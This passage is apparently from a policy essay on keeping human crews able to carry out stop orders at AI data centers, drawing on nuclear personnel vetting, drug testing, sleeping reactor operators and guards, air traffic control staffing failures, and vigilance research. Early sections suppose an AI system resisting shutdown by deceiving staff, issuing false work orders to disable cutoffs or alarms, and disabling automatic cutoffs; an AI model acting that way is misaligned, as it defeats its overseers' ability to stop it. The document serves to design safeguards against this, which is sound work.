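Staff who must judge the danger themselves are the most exposed to manipulation, because they have to listen to arguments about it. Under a stop order, they can ignore those arguments and check only whether the order is valid. An impostor could still claim that the authority had canceled the order, or that a missing permission signal was just a technical fault. The law should therefore let staff stop the system on fairly weak evidence, but require a signed release before they continue after a stop order or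 a failed signal. A phone call should never count as a release, whoever seems to be calling.

Deception could also look like routine work. Technicians take many of their tasks from software that issues work orders, and an AI system with access to it could tell a technician to replace a working cutoff or disconnect an alarm. The technician would follow the order without knowing it was deceptive. A second licensed employee should approve any work on shutdown equipment after checking it against drawings kept off the network. Any AI assistant the crew uses for daily work should be a different model from the ones in the building and should run at another site.

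## Vetting staff and keeping them fit for duty

A genuine stop order achieves nothing if the technician who receives it is drunk or has taken a bribe to ignore it. According to *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* (Chirayath, 2024), the two main aims of programs that screen nuclear staff are to prevent insider threats and to ensure that people with critical access are reliable and physically and mentally fit. An insider is someone with authorized access who could misuse it.

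### How a nuclear plant decides whom to trust

The access rule for U.S. reactors, 10 CFR 73.56 (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*), covers everyone who may enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort, anyone who could harm safety or security electronically, even remotely, and the officials who review applications. An AI rule should cover the same groups, because someone who can close a breaker remotely is as dangerous as someone standing beside it.

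Applicants must first consent to an investigation. The company confirms their identity, including their Social Security number or immigration status, and asks about their work over the past three years. It must contact every employer from the most recent year. It also reviews their credit history, speaks to references outside the family and uses their fingerprints to obtain any criminal record.

Applicants then take a standardized psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose scores raise concern, as well as everyone applying for the most sensitive jobs, such as reactor operators, armed guards and network administrators. A reviewing official at the company makes the decision. Rejected applicants can learn the reasons and ask for an impartial internal review, but they cannot enter the plant during the review. Other plants cannot admit them, even with an escort,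 unless they pass a full new investigation.

After that, colleagues do much of the monitoring. Everyone with access must pass an exam on recognizing worrying behavior, take refresher training every year and report what they notice. They must also report their own arrests. A reviewing official who has reason to doubt someone must withdraw that person's access during the inquiry. The company repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For sensitive jobs, it repeats them every three years and adds a new psychological assessment every five.

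A separate security rule, 10 CFR 73.55, requires each plant to combine this vetting with its drug testing, physical security and computer security in an insider mitigation program. Guards learn to recognize tampering and make randomly timed patrols of areas with important equipment. Managers must also re-approve the list of people allowed into each vital area, which holds the equipment most important to safety, at least every 31 days. These measures limit what an insider can do if the vetting has failed. NRC security orders issued after September 2001 made background investigations more thorough, according to the Federal Register (2009).

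### Drug tests and working hours

The fitness-for-duty rules are in 10 CFR Part 26. Workers take drug and alcohol tests before they get access, when a supervisor has reason to suspect them, and at random. Each year a plant must carry out at least half as many random tests as it has workers in the program. If it draws names independently throughout the year, some workers are tested more than once, and any one worker has about a 39% chance of at least one test. A worker who fails a test loses access for at least 14 days the first time and at least five years the second. Anyone who tries to cheat on a test loses access permanently.

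Part 26 also limits the hours of operators, guards and some other staff. They may normally work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, or 72 hours in any seven days. A plant must also give them a minimum number of days off or keep their average to at most 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks.

The 54-hour limit would be a useful check on the five-employee post described earlier. If one of the five resigned, the other four could cover all 168 hours by averaging 42 hours each. If a second left, the remaining three would average 56 hours even if nobody took a day off, which would break the rule. The company would therefore have to start training a replacement after the first resignation.

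### What the checks catch

*Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026) cites NRC slides showing that 1,174 workers failed drug or alcohol tests in 2025, the most in five years. Plants also caught a record 293 people trying to cheat. A common method is to bring synthetic urine. These totals may have risen because more people used drugs, plants tested more people, or plants got better at detecting cheating.

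Tests before access find most contractor violations, while random tests find a larger share of violations among a plant's own employees. According to draft 2018 figures from the federal substance abuse agency (SAMHSA, 2019), tests before access found 75% of contractor violations. Random tests found 14% of contractor violations and 47% of employee violations.

On July 17, 2025, a licensed operator at the Watts Bar nuclear plant took a random drug test during a training week. No supervisor had seen a reason to order a test. The operator worked a licensed shift two days later, and on July 28 the laboratory reported cocaine well above the federal limit. Random testing found a problem that colleagues had missed, but it didn't keep the operator from the controls before the result came back. The test also couldn't show whether the operator was impaired on that shift, because traces of cocaine remain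 after its effects have worn off.

The laboratories make mistakes too. Plants test them by sending disguised samples with known contents, and every year some laboratories report wrong results, sometimes by missing a drug.

Outsiders can learn much less about how well the background checks work. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 64 findings from 162 security inspections in 2025, and 62 of the findings were of very low significance. The inspections covered access authorization and fitness for duty along with cybersecurity, guard training and other subjects. Findings fell 48% from the year before, which the NRC attributes partly to better results in several areas and partly to a change in how it inspects. The NRC withholds the details to keep them from attackers.

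### What the checks miss

Known cases of sabotage by nuclear insiders are rare, and the saboteurs' motives vary. In 1979 two employees at the Surry plant in Virginia poured a corrosive chemical over new fuel, and said they had wanted to expose poor security. In December 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, who had worked at the unfinished Koeberg plant in South Africa, planted four mines there for the African National Congress. In August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at the Doel plant in Belgium, and the reactor stayed shut for more than four months. The authorities have not publicly identified the culprit, but they learned that a former contractor who had passed the plant's vetting had gone to fight in Syria.

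A background check can find a past conviction or an unpaid loan, but it can't detect a bribe that hasn't been offered yet, and it offers almost no protection against a threat to an employee's child. Colleagues might notice the strain on a threatened employee, but on a two-person night shift the only colleague may be facing the same threat. The nuclear program also doesn't test whether a sober, honest person would give in to a good argument from an AI system.

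### The changes the NRC proposed in 2026

The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on June 26, would cut the random testing rate from 50% to 25% for most of the plant companies' own employees. The rate would stay at 50% for licensed operators, guards, the staff who run the testing program and supervisors of safety or security work. According to Moltzen, it would also stay at 50% for contractors. The NRC argues, based on about 35 years of data, that employees rarely test positive and that contractors test positive two to three times as often.

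The change would eliminate an estimated 12,600 tests a year, which implies it affects about 50,000 employees. Each employee's chance of being tested in a given year would fall from about 39% to 22%. New York State objected that the NRC had not supported the cut with a substantive analysis. That objection seems fair. The possibility of a random test may be part of the reason so few employees test positive, and 35 years of data at high testing rates can't show how they would behave if tests were half as frequent.

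Other parts of the proposal would probably improve the program. Plants could use saliva tests in every situation, with the collector watching, which would make synthetic urine useless. The NRC says that 25% to 30% of drug violations each year are attempts to cheat the test. Plants with very small staffs would have to pool their workers with those of other plants for random testing, because people in a small group can guess when a test is due.

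On access, the proposal would end repeat credit checks and move some details of identity checking from the rule into guidance. Supervisors who see an employee often would no longer need to write an annual review. Companies could check criminal records less frequently if they joined an FBI service that reports new arrests automatically. That seems a good exchange, because under the present rule a company could take years to discover an arrest that an employee concealed. Companies would also audit their access programs every three years instead of two.

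The proposal would change the access rule's requirement from "high assurance" that people are trustworthy to "reasonable assurance", which the NRC's commissioners decided in 2016 means the same thing in practice. It would also let plants use different limits on working hours for up to 60 days when a storm, an epidemic or a similar event keeps staff on site, and would end annual fatigue reports to the NRC. The agency expects the whole package, including large changes to physical security, to save industry and government about $45 million a year at a 7% discount rate.

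None of this was in force at the end of October. Public comments closed on July 27. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on reusing government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under President Trump's 2025 order to reform the agency. A second proposal, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on May 1, would also amend the fitness-for-duty and security rules. The law firm Pillsbury says the two proposals shift toward more remote fitness assessments and more flexible fatigue management.

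### Two opposite insiders

An AI site has to guard against both reluctant insiders, who won't stop a dangerous system, and saboteurs, who stop or damage a safe one. The reluctance might come from a bribe, a threat, loyalty to the company or an argument from the system itself.

Nuclear vetting is designed mostly to catch saboteurs. A deeply loyal technician with a clean record would pass every check in 73.56 and might still refuse to shut down servers that earn hundreds of thousands of dollars an hour. Behavioral observation could make such reluctance more common. If staff must report colleagues who seem hostile to the site's work, they may report a technician who voices worries about the AI system, and the company may then remove the person most likely to obey a stop order.

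The usual defense against an insider is two-person control, where nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. American missile crews work this way. Sabotage becomes harder because it requires an accomplice, but one reluctant person can also block a necessary action.

Suppose each person on duty has a 1% chance of being a reluctant insider and a 1% chance of being a saboteur, independently of the others. Both percentages are invented. The table shows how often a necessary stop would fail and how often insiders could cause a wrongful one.

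| Who can stop the servers | Necessary stop fails | Wrongful stop possible |
|---|---|---|
| The only person on duty | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two people | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two people acting together | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three people | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If *r* is each person's chance of being reluctant and *s* the chance of being a saboteur, then requiring both of two people changes the figures as follows:

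*chance that a necessary stop fails = 1 − (1 − r)² ≈ 2r*

*chance that a wrongful stop is possible = s²*

Requiring two people to act together makes wrongful stops a hundred times rarer than with a single technician, but nearly doubles failures to act. Letting either person act alone has the opposite effect. The best compromise in the table is to require any two of three people to act, but that adds a third post and about five more employees.

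These figures overestimate the protection that reluctance provides, because they treat people on the same shift as independent. In fact, those people share a manager and a bonus scheme. If something swayed the whole crew at once in 0.5% of cases, no arrangement of keys could bring the failure rate below 0.5%. Criminals can also coerce everyone they need. In December 2004 a gang in Belfast took hostages at the homes of two Northern Bank officials and forced the officials to help steal £26.5 million from the vault.

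For most stops, letting either person act is still the right choice. A wrongful stop at a data hall usually costs money and reveals who ordered it, whereas a failed stop could let a dangerous system escape. Two-person control belongs on actions that help a dangerous system or hide tampering, including restarts, work on shutdown equipment and changes to who has access. Cutting power to a whole site might justify the two-of-three arrangement, because it can damage hardware and put people in the building at risk.

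Under 10 CFR 11.11, as published on FindLaw, some sites that hold nuclear material must list the jobs in which a person could commit sabotage alone, with certain kinds of help, or by directing or coercing someone else. An AI company should make two such lists, one of jobs in which a person could wrongly stop the servers and one of jobs in which a person could keep them from being stopped. The second list would probably include some jobs that nobody thinks of as operator jobs, such as administering the badge system, because the administrator could lock the crew out of the switchgear room.

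### How AI companies vet people now

Cloud companies already run background checks. Amazon's cloud division says it checks criminal records, where the law allows, to a depth that depends on the employee's position and access. Google says it verifies education and past employment and may also check criminal and credit records. Microsoft screens American cloud staff with access to customers' data, first when they take the job and then every two years, which is more often than the nuclear rule requires for reactor operators. ISO 27001, an international security standard that many data centers follow, calls for background checks in proportion to the risk but lets each company decide how thorough they are.

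These checks exist mainly to protect data. No general U.S. law requires data center staff to take random drug tests or a psychological assessment, or limits their hours as Part 26 does. Contractors widen the gap because they make up roughly half the workforce at a typical Virginia data center, and their own employer may do the screening. In the nuclear industry, contractors test positive at a higher rate than employees.

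An applicant can also pass a background check by using someone else's identity. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. The operative had used a stolen American identity and passed four video interviews. Remote staff with access to power or network controls should therefore have to prove their identity in person.

Badge records are weak evidence of who is on site, too. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned the badge of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, at a company building while Ding was in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips. An inspector checking that a site has its minimum crew would need to see the workers in person as well as the badge logs.

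AI developers have concentrated on preventing model theft. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced security measures for its most capable model, including two-person approval for access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That month it also narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, mainly for military and intelligence work. Such measures would make models harder to steal but wouldn't make workers such as electricians more willing to shut one down.

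### Objections to vetting data center crews

Vetting would be intrusive. The nuclear rule lets an employer look into a worker's debts, arrests and state of mind, and has colleagues report on each other. Its protections are worth copying, including written consent, the right to correct errors, confidential files and an appeal. The law should apply only to people who could stop the servers or keep them from being stopped. At the Wisconsin site that might be a few dozen of the 550 employees.

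A more serious worry is that the company decides who keeps access. In 1998 the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California sent a control room foreman who had repeatedly raised safety concerns for a psychiatric examination, then barred the foreman from the plant. Whether or not that decision was justified, a data center company could use the same power against a technician who had stopped the servers. The regulator, not the employer, should therefore hear appeals from licensed staff, and should do so quickly because they can't work without access.

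Cost is a weak objection to vetting and testing staff at the largest sites. At an assumed $10,000 per person per year, covering 31 licensed employees would cost $310,000 a year. The Wisconsin site would lose that much in about 21 minutes of downtime at the prices assumed earlier.

The labor shortage is a stronger objection. More than half of data center operators already struggle to fill vacancies, and drug tests would exclude some good electricians who use marijuana legally at home. Sharing vetting results between companies would help, just as nuclear plants are allowed to rely on each other's checks. A regulator could also let new staff work under escort until their checks are complete, as long as they do not count toward the minimum crew.

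Critics of psychological screening are probably right that it can't find saboteurs. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is a saboteur and a test wrongly flags 5% of honest people. Among the 3,100 licensed employees in the earlier 100-site example, it would flag about 155 honest people, and there would probably be no saboteur to find. Under the nuclear rule, a worrying score leads only to an interview, which limits the damage. Screening may still help find people who are too unwell to work safely, which is a more common problem.

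The NRC already lets some plants skip these assessments. Under eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, a lighter set of checks applies to certain advanced reactors. The June proposal would extend it to other plants that could show an attack would not cause a large release of radiation even if nobody responded. An AI company might ask for a similar exemption, arguing that its automatic cutoffs work without people. A regulator should be slow to agree, since an AI system or an insider might disable the cutoffs first.

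For AI sites, the most useful checks may be ones that nuclear plants don't emphasize. A technician whose bonus depends on uptime, or who owns a lot of the company's stock, has a reason to hesitate over every stop order. A law could ban such bonuses for licensed staff and require them to disclose large shareholdings. It could also give them a confidential way to report bribes or threats to the regulator, and provide protection for their families.

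Random testing would have to cover several sites at once. At the nuclear industry's annual rate of 50%, a crew of 31 would take about 16 tests a year, few enough for people to notice a pattern. A shared pool of 3,100 would take about 1,550, and workers at any one site could not predict when they would be tested. The larger pool would also give the regulator enough results to compare companies' violation and cheating rates, as PNNL, a federal laboratory, has proposed for nuclear plants.

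## Staff asleep, absent or doing two jobs

A technician who has passed every background check and drug test can still be asleep or on the way home when a stop order arrives. Staff at nuclear plants and airport towers have slept on duty and left early, usually when the schedule showed a full crew.

### Peach Bottom, 1987

On March 24, 1987, the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The next day the agency began keeping inspectors in the room almost continuously. On March 31 it ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. The other was already down for refueling.

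The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reported that control room staff had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. At least twice, three of the four people running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) told the NRC's commissioners that operators had also played video games on duty and at times left the control room area unattended.

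The NRC concluded that managers either knew about this and condoned it or should have known, which leaves open how much the senior managers knew. The shift supervisors almost certainly knew, since some of them were among the people at fault.

The NRC had already made the rules clear. In 1981 it sent plants a circular about keeping operators alert and keeping games and televisions out of control rooms, and it repeated the points in 1985. It also had an office for its own inspectors at Peach Bottom, but it began investigating only after receiving a tip.

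In August 1988 the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, its largest fine to that date. It also announced fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators, its first penalties on individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The other three of the plant's 36 licensed operators received citations without fines, according to *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018), a critical account for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

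The commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart. One reactor restarted in May and the other in December. The Los Angeles Times put the company's losses from the closure at about $250 million, so the record fine was about 0.5% of that amount.

By then the company had replaced managers from the shift level up to the chief executive, hiring about half of the new ones from outside. It had begun promoting people for performance instead of seniority, and had created a shift manager's job to put more management in the control room. It had also replaced the high-backed control room chairs with less comfortable ones. The NRC had capped operators' hours at 60 a week, below the 72 that Part 26 now allows. Of the 39 operators at the time of the vote, 24 had been there before the shutdown.

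Managers had tolerated the problem, so it made sense to replace them as well as retrain the operators. But the new arrangement was fragile. When an NRC commissioner visited in March 1989, four of the six shift managers were due to move to other jobs within 6 to 10 months, according to a memo filed with Stello's paper.

### The inspector who struggled to stay awake

During its own investigation, the plant's owner heard that an operator twice had to wake an NRC inspector in the control room. The inspector was one of two the NRC had sent to watch the operators on the night of March 29–30, 1987.

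The NRC's internal investigators interviewed the people on that shift. The operator reported seeing the inspector's eyes close and chin drop at about 2 a.m. and again an hour or two later. Each time, the operator started a conversation. The operator could not say whether the inspector had been asleep, and the inspector denied being asleep. The inspector reported getting tired at around 5 a.m. and leaving for about half an hour to recover. Door records showed that at least one inspector was in the room all night, except for 27 minutes when both had gone to lunch.

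The investigators did not substantiate the allegation, though they concluded that the inspector had been "in danger of inadvertently falling asleep." The owner had an obvious interest in embarrassing the NRC, but the inspector also reported having trouble staying awake while checking for sleeping operators. The NRC had planned for that by assigning two inspectors to each night shift, so that one could take a break while the other watched. A data center crew will also need two people on each night shift for this reason.

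### The sleeping guards of 2007

Twenty years later, contract guards were sleeping on duty at the same plant. They belonged to the armed team that waits in a "ready room" until someone detects an intruder. That team is about as close as the nuclear industry comes to a crew waiting for a stop order.

According to Lochbaum's timeline, the NRC received the allegation on March 27, 2007, and wrote to the owner about it a month later. The owner replied that the guards were attentive. In June a guard told security managers about videos of colleagues asleep, and the managers told the guard to stop filming. NRC inspectors visited on August 22 and found the guards attentive. On September 10 a New York television station broadcast the videos, one of them shot 12 days before that inspection. A week later the guard who had made the reports was suspended over "trustworthiness concerns".

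In February 2008 the NRC issued a "white" finding, the second-lowest of its four grades, with no fine or shutdown order. It judged that the plant's security plan as a whole had still protected the public. Lochbaum objects that the NRC had severely punished similar conduct in 1987. A sleeping reactor crew is arguably more dangerous than sleeping guards, because guards matter only if someone attacks. But a regulator could use the same reasoning to treat a sleeping data center crew leniently, since that crew matters only if a stop order comes.

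### Brief lapses at reactors

Reactor crews sometimes fall below the legal minimum by mistake. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes seven cases from 1992 to 1994 that lasted roughly 35 minutes in total. The shortest lasted 5 to 10 seconds and the longest about 22 minutes.

At the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey, two senior operators left the control room by different exits, each thinking the other was staying. The remaining operators noticed and paged one of them, who returned within three minutes. At the Robinson plant in South Carolina, an adviser without an operator's license saw the last operator step away from the controls and immediately called them back.

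The 22-minute lapse happened at Byron, in Illinois, while one reactor was at full power. A senior operator who did not usually work in the control room took over so that a colleague could tour the plant, then left to look into an equipment problem. The other operators did not realize they had no senior operator until someone contacted the control room to speak to the first one.

These cases are mostly reassuring, because the lapses were short, look like honest mistakes, and were usually caught by people who knew the rule. In some cases, the NRC penalized companies and individual operators. Plants responded with discipline and training, and some put clips or bands on operators' security cards as a reminder not to walk out. A data center could go further and have the door sound an alarm when the last licensed person tries to leave.

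### Lone controllers at night, 2011

In March 2011, the pilots of an airliner had to land on their own at Reagan National Airport because the only controller on duty had fallen asleep. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine recounts the case in its summary of a Washington Post report. In April, a controller at Reno, Nevada, fell asleep and was out of contact for about 16 minutes while a medical flight carrying a patient was trying to land. The pilot talked to a regional radar center instead and landed safely.

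That same day the FAA ordered a second controller onto the midnight shift at 27 towers that had only one, according to the Department of Transportation's *The FAA Announces Additional Staffing at 27 Control Towers*.

The announcement also described two incidents that happened with more than one controller on duty. At Boeing Field in Seattle, a controller fell asleep on a morning shift while two colleagues were working. The controller already faced discipline for falling asleep twice during an evening shift in January. In Lubbock, Texas, two controllers on a midnight shift failed to hand over a departing aircraft, and a controller in Fort Worth had to try repeatedly to reach them about another aircraft. In Seattle, the colleagues kept handling the traffic, so that case still supports having more than one person on duty.

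The FAA also required at least nine hours off between shifts, and that time has to cover the drive home and back as well as sleep. Within a year, controllers' schedules had broken the rule nearly 4,000 times, at more than half of the towers, according to AASM. If about 12,000 controllers each worked about 200 shifts a year, the violations affected only about one shift in 600. A separate requirement for a break before a midnight shift took effect only in January 2025, and the FAA (2025) later wrote it into its standing order on running air traffic facilities.

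### Reagan National, January 2025

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airplanes using the runways, jobs the tower could have split between two people.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates accidents, rejected a staffing shortage as the explanation, although the tower was below its staffing target. The tower had enough people to split the two jobs, but the supervisor chose not to, according to NTSB chairwoman Homendy in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

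Ten to 15 minutes before the collision, the controller felt "a little overwhelmed" and thought about asking for the jobs to be split, but then a helicopter left the area and the load seemed manageable. About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller was responsible for seven airplanes and five helicopters. The supervisor later told investigators that there had been only one helicopter at a time. After working other positions, the supervisor had supervised for more than two hours without a break, and no rule required one.

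Investigators could not find out why the jobs had been combined earlier that day. In June 2024 the tower had dropped its requirement to record the reason. Some controllers preferred to combine the jobs so that they did not have to coordinate with a colleague.

The combined jobs were one cause among several. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its probable cause with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to act on warnings, and its reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It then cites the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet. It also lists the tower team's heavy workload and the lack of any process for judging risk as conditions changed as additional causal factors. The NTSB concluded only that the helicopter might have received a better warning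 if two people had done the two jobs.

The NTSB recommended time limits for supervisors. It also recommended that towers log each time they combine another position with the one that controls the runways, and give the reason. A data center rule should require a similar log. It should also specify in advance when combined jobs are to be split, because the controller and the supervisor both misjudged when help was needed.

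### LaGuardia, March 2026

At 11:37 p.m. on March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died and 39 other people went to the hospital, according to the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). The truck was on its way to another plane, where a strong odor was making flight attendants ill.

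Two controllers were working in the tower. One was handling both runway and ground traffic because of an emergency, according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*. Weather delays had pushed the number of flights after 10 p.m. to more than double the number scheduled.

A jet and a vehicle collided at LaGuardia in 1997 while one controller was doing every job in the tower, according to ABC7 New York's *Staffers may have violated procedure night of deadly LaGuardia plane collision*. The tower's procedures now bar combining all positions into one before midnight or during the first 90 minutes of a shift, whichever is later, Carrier Management (2026) reported. The 2026 crash happened 23 minutes before midnight. The two-person crew matched the tower's normal night schedule, according to the preliminary findings in CBS News' *Firefighter in deadly LaGuardia Airport runway crash heard "stop" message*, but two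 people could keep the jobs separate only until an emergency occupied one of them.

In August, *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early* (Funk, 2026) quoted a government official who said that two more controllers had been scheduled to work past the time of the crash but had left about an hour early. Controllers call this an "early shove," in which someone whose required break falls at the end of a shift goes home instead. The early departures may explain why Bloomberg's *LaGuardia traffic was guided by 2 controllers at time of crash* had reported four controllers on duty but only two in the room at the top of the tower.

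Former officials and other experts told Funk that the early shove is common nationwide. One of them, who had worked at LaGuardia and later oversaw air traffic control investigations, had seen it repeatedly over decades. Managers presumably knew too. The habit is easier to understand given that many controllers work six days a week because of staff shortages, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). The Transportation Secretary called it timecard fraud, and the FAA is seeking to discipline the two controllers, possibly by firing them.

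The NTSB has not determined whether the controllers' early departures or the staffing level contributed to the crash, according to AVweb's *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers*, and its final report will probably appear in 2027. Soon after the crash, its chairwoman warned against "pointing fingers at controllers", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Investigators have found that the truck started moving while the runway's warning lights were still on, and that the tower's collision warning system gave no alert because the truck had no transponder to report its position.

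The tower told the truck to stop about 12 seconds before the impact. A firefighter heard "stop, stop, stop" but did not know whom it was for. The truck was already on the runway by the time a second message named it. A stop order to a data center should therefore begin with the name of the site and the hall.

In October 2026 the FAA and the controllers' union announced a deal with a 2.8% pay raise (Shepardson and Oladipo, *US air traffic controllers to get 2.8% pay raise under FAA deal*, 2026). It also changes how towers schedule controllers and track their time (Ryan, *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase*, 2026). Controllers must now badge in and out of their facilities (Cedar News, *NATCA Deal Unlocks 2.8% After Months*, 2026). Badge records should expose most early departures, but they won't show whether a controller in the building is at the controls or in the break room.

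### Bored crews and overloaded crews

The table compares the main cases by likely cause. Some entries are judgments, because investigators did not examine every cause in every case.

| Case | Night work | Little to do | Tolerant managers | Staff shortage | Combined jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom operators, 1987 | Mostly | Probably | Yes | No sign of one | No |
| Peach Bottom guards, 2007 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No sign of one | No |
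| Reagan National and Reno, 2011 | Yes | Yes | The FAA had accepted one-person shifts | One person by design | Yes |
| Reagan National, 2025 | Evening | No | The supervisor kept the jobs combined | Below target, but not the reason | Yes |
| LaGuardia, 2026 | Late evening | No | Early departures reportedly common | Not yet determined | Yes |

People fell asleep when they had little to do, usually at night. The controllers in the two collisions were awake but had too much to do. More staff might help an overloaded crew, but people at Peach Bottom fell asleep even though the plant had enough staff.

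Staff shortages probably matter more than the table suggests. Arab News' *LaGuardia controller staffing may have violated procedures on night of collision* reports that controllers told Reuters they combine jobs more often because they are short of staff, including supervisors. People who work six days a week also have more reason to leave early and more trouble staying awake.

Managers who tolerate these lapses are the hardest cause to correct, because correcting the other causes is their job. At Peach Bottom in 2007, a guard gave security managers evidence that other guards were sleeping, and they told him to stop filming. The confidential channel suggested earlier for reporting bribes and threats should also take reports of sleeping colleagues.

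A data center crew could suffer from both boredom and overload. On an ordinary night it would have as little to do as the guards in the ready room. But a stop order might arrive during a fire alarm or a power failure, while customers were calling about servers that were down. The crew may have other work, but the law should require that at least two people can drop it immediately, and that neither of them also has to run the emergency response.

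### How rare these failures are

Known cases are very rare compared with the number of shifts worked. Roughly 60 American nuclear plants running three shifts a day would have had about 2.6 million shifts between 1987 and 2026. Five months at Peach Bottom is about 150 night shifts. If operators slept on all of them and nobody slept anywhere else, that would be about one shift in 17,000.

The true figure is almost certainly higher, because naps go undetected unless someone needs the sleeper or reports them. The NRC learned about the operators and the guards at Peach Bottom from tips. Its inspection of the guards in August 2007 found nothing wrong. There seems to be no public count of controllers leaving early. The Transportation Secretary attributed early departures to "a small percentage" of controllers, while Funk's experts called them common.

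Sleeping controllers are easier to discover than a sleeping data center crew would be, because pilots call them. If calls arrive at random, on average λ per minute, the chance that at least one comes during a nap of *T* minutes is:

*chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−λT)*

With one call an hour, a 16-minute nap like the one at Reno has about a 23% chance of being discovered. A data center crew might hear from its regulator only once a month, in an unannounced test, which would have about a one in 2,700 chance of catching the same nap. A regulator that tested this rarely and never found anyone asleep would have little evidence that crews stay awake. A simple remedy would be to call each crew at random several times a night and require two people to answer within a few minutes.

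Peach Bottom is also evidence that a government can enforce a presence rule. The NRC closed the plant within about a week of the tip and kept it closed for more than two years, although nobody had been hurt. An AI regulator would need the same power but could close sites for much shorter periods. At the earlier estimate of $890,000 an hour, closing the Wisconsin site for one day would cost the company about $21 million.

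The FAA is in a weaker position because it runs the towers as well as regulating them, and closing one strands passengers. An AI regulator could face similar pressure to keep a site open if hospitals or banks came to depend on a single data center. The regulator could close the site more easily if the law required such customers to have a backup elsewhere.

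## How reliance on automation weakens human monitoring

Calling a crew at random can show that its members are awake, but people who are awake still miss things, for reasons psychologists have studied since the Second World War. Attention fades during a long watch, even in people who are trying hard. People also monitor a machine poorly when it has nearly always worked, a tendency called automation complacency. Skills decay when a machine takes over the work, so someone who notices a fault may no longer know how to deal with it.

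### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how improving machines can leave their operators less prepared. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators with the tasks that couldn't be automated, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

An operator normally takes over from automation after something has gone wrong, when the work requires more skill than usual and the operator has had little recent practice. The operator may also know little about what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

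Automated systems are hard to monitor. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

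Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She also warned that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A data center could lose skills in the same way if its first electricians helped install the switchgear but their successors have only watched it on a screen.

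Bainbridge proposed automatic shutdown for plants that are simple and cheap to shut down. That supports the automatic trips recommended earlier, but stopping a data hall is rarely cheap, so companies will probably want a person to decide in doubtful cases.

### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth used to investigate this. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step each second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

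Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low, but a break restored it completely. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies research review, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Later experiments varied considerably. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

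One of Mackworth's variations resembles the job of waiting for a stop order. Participants watched the clock for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. They did worse overall than people who only watched the clock. After an hour, they received a message urging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, since Mackworth also found that simply urging people to pay attention had no effect.

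Psychologists still disagree about what fades. Signal detection theory, which many of them use, separates a watcher's ability to tell signals from background noise from the amount of evidence the watcher wants before reporting one. The usual measure of that ability is:

*d′ = (average strength of signals − average strength of noise) ÷ standard deviation*

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers became more reluctant to report signals, with no loss of sensitivity. Mackworth and Taylor found in the same year that sensitivity declined. People may also look away or daydream for part of the watch, which could look like either effect.

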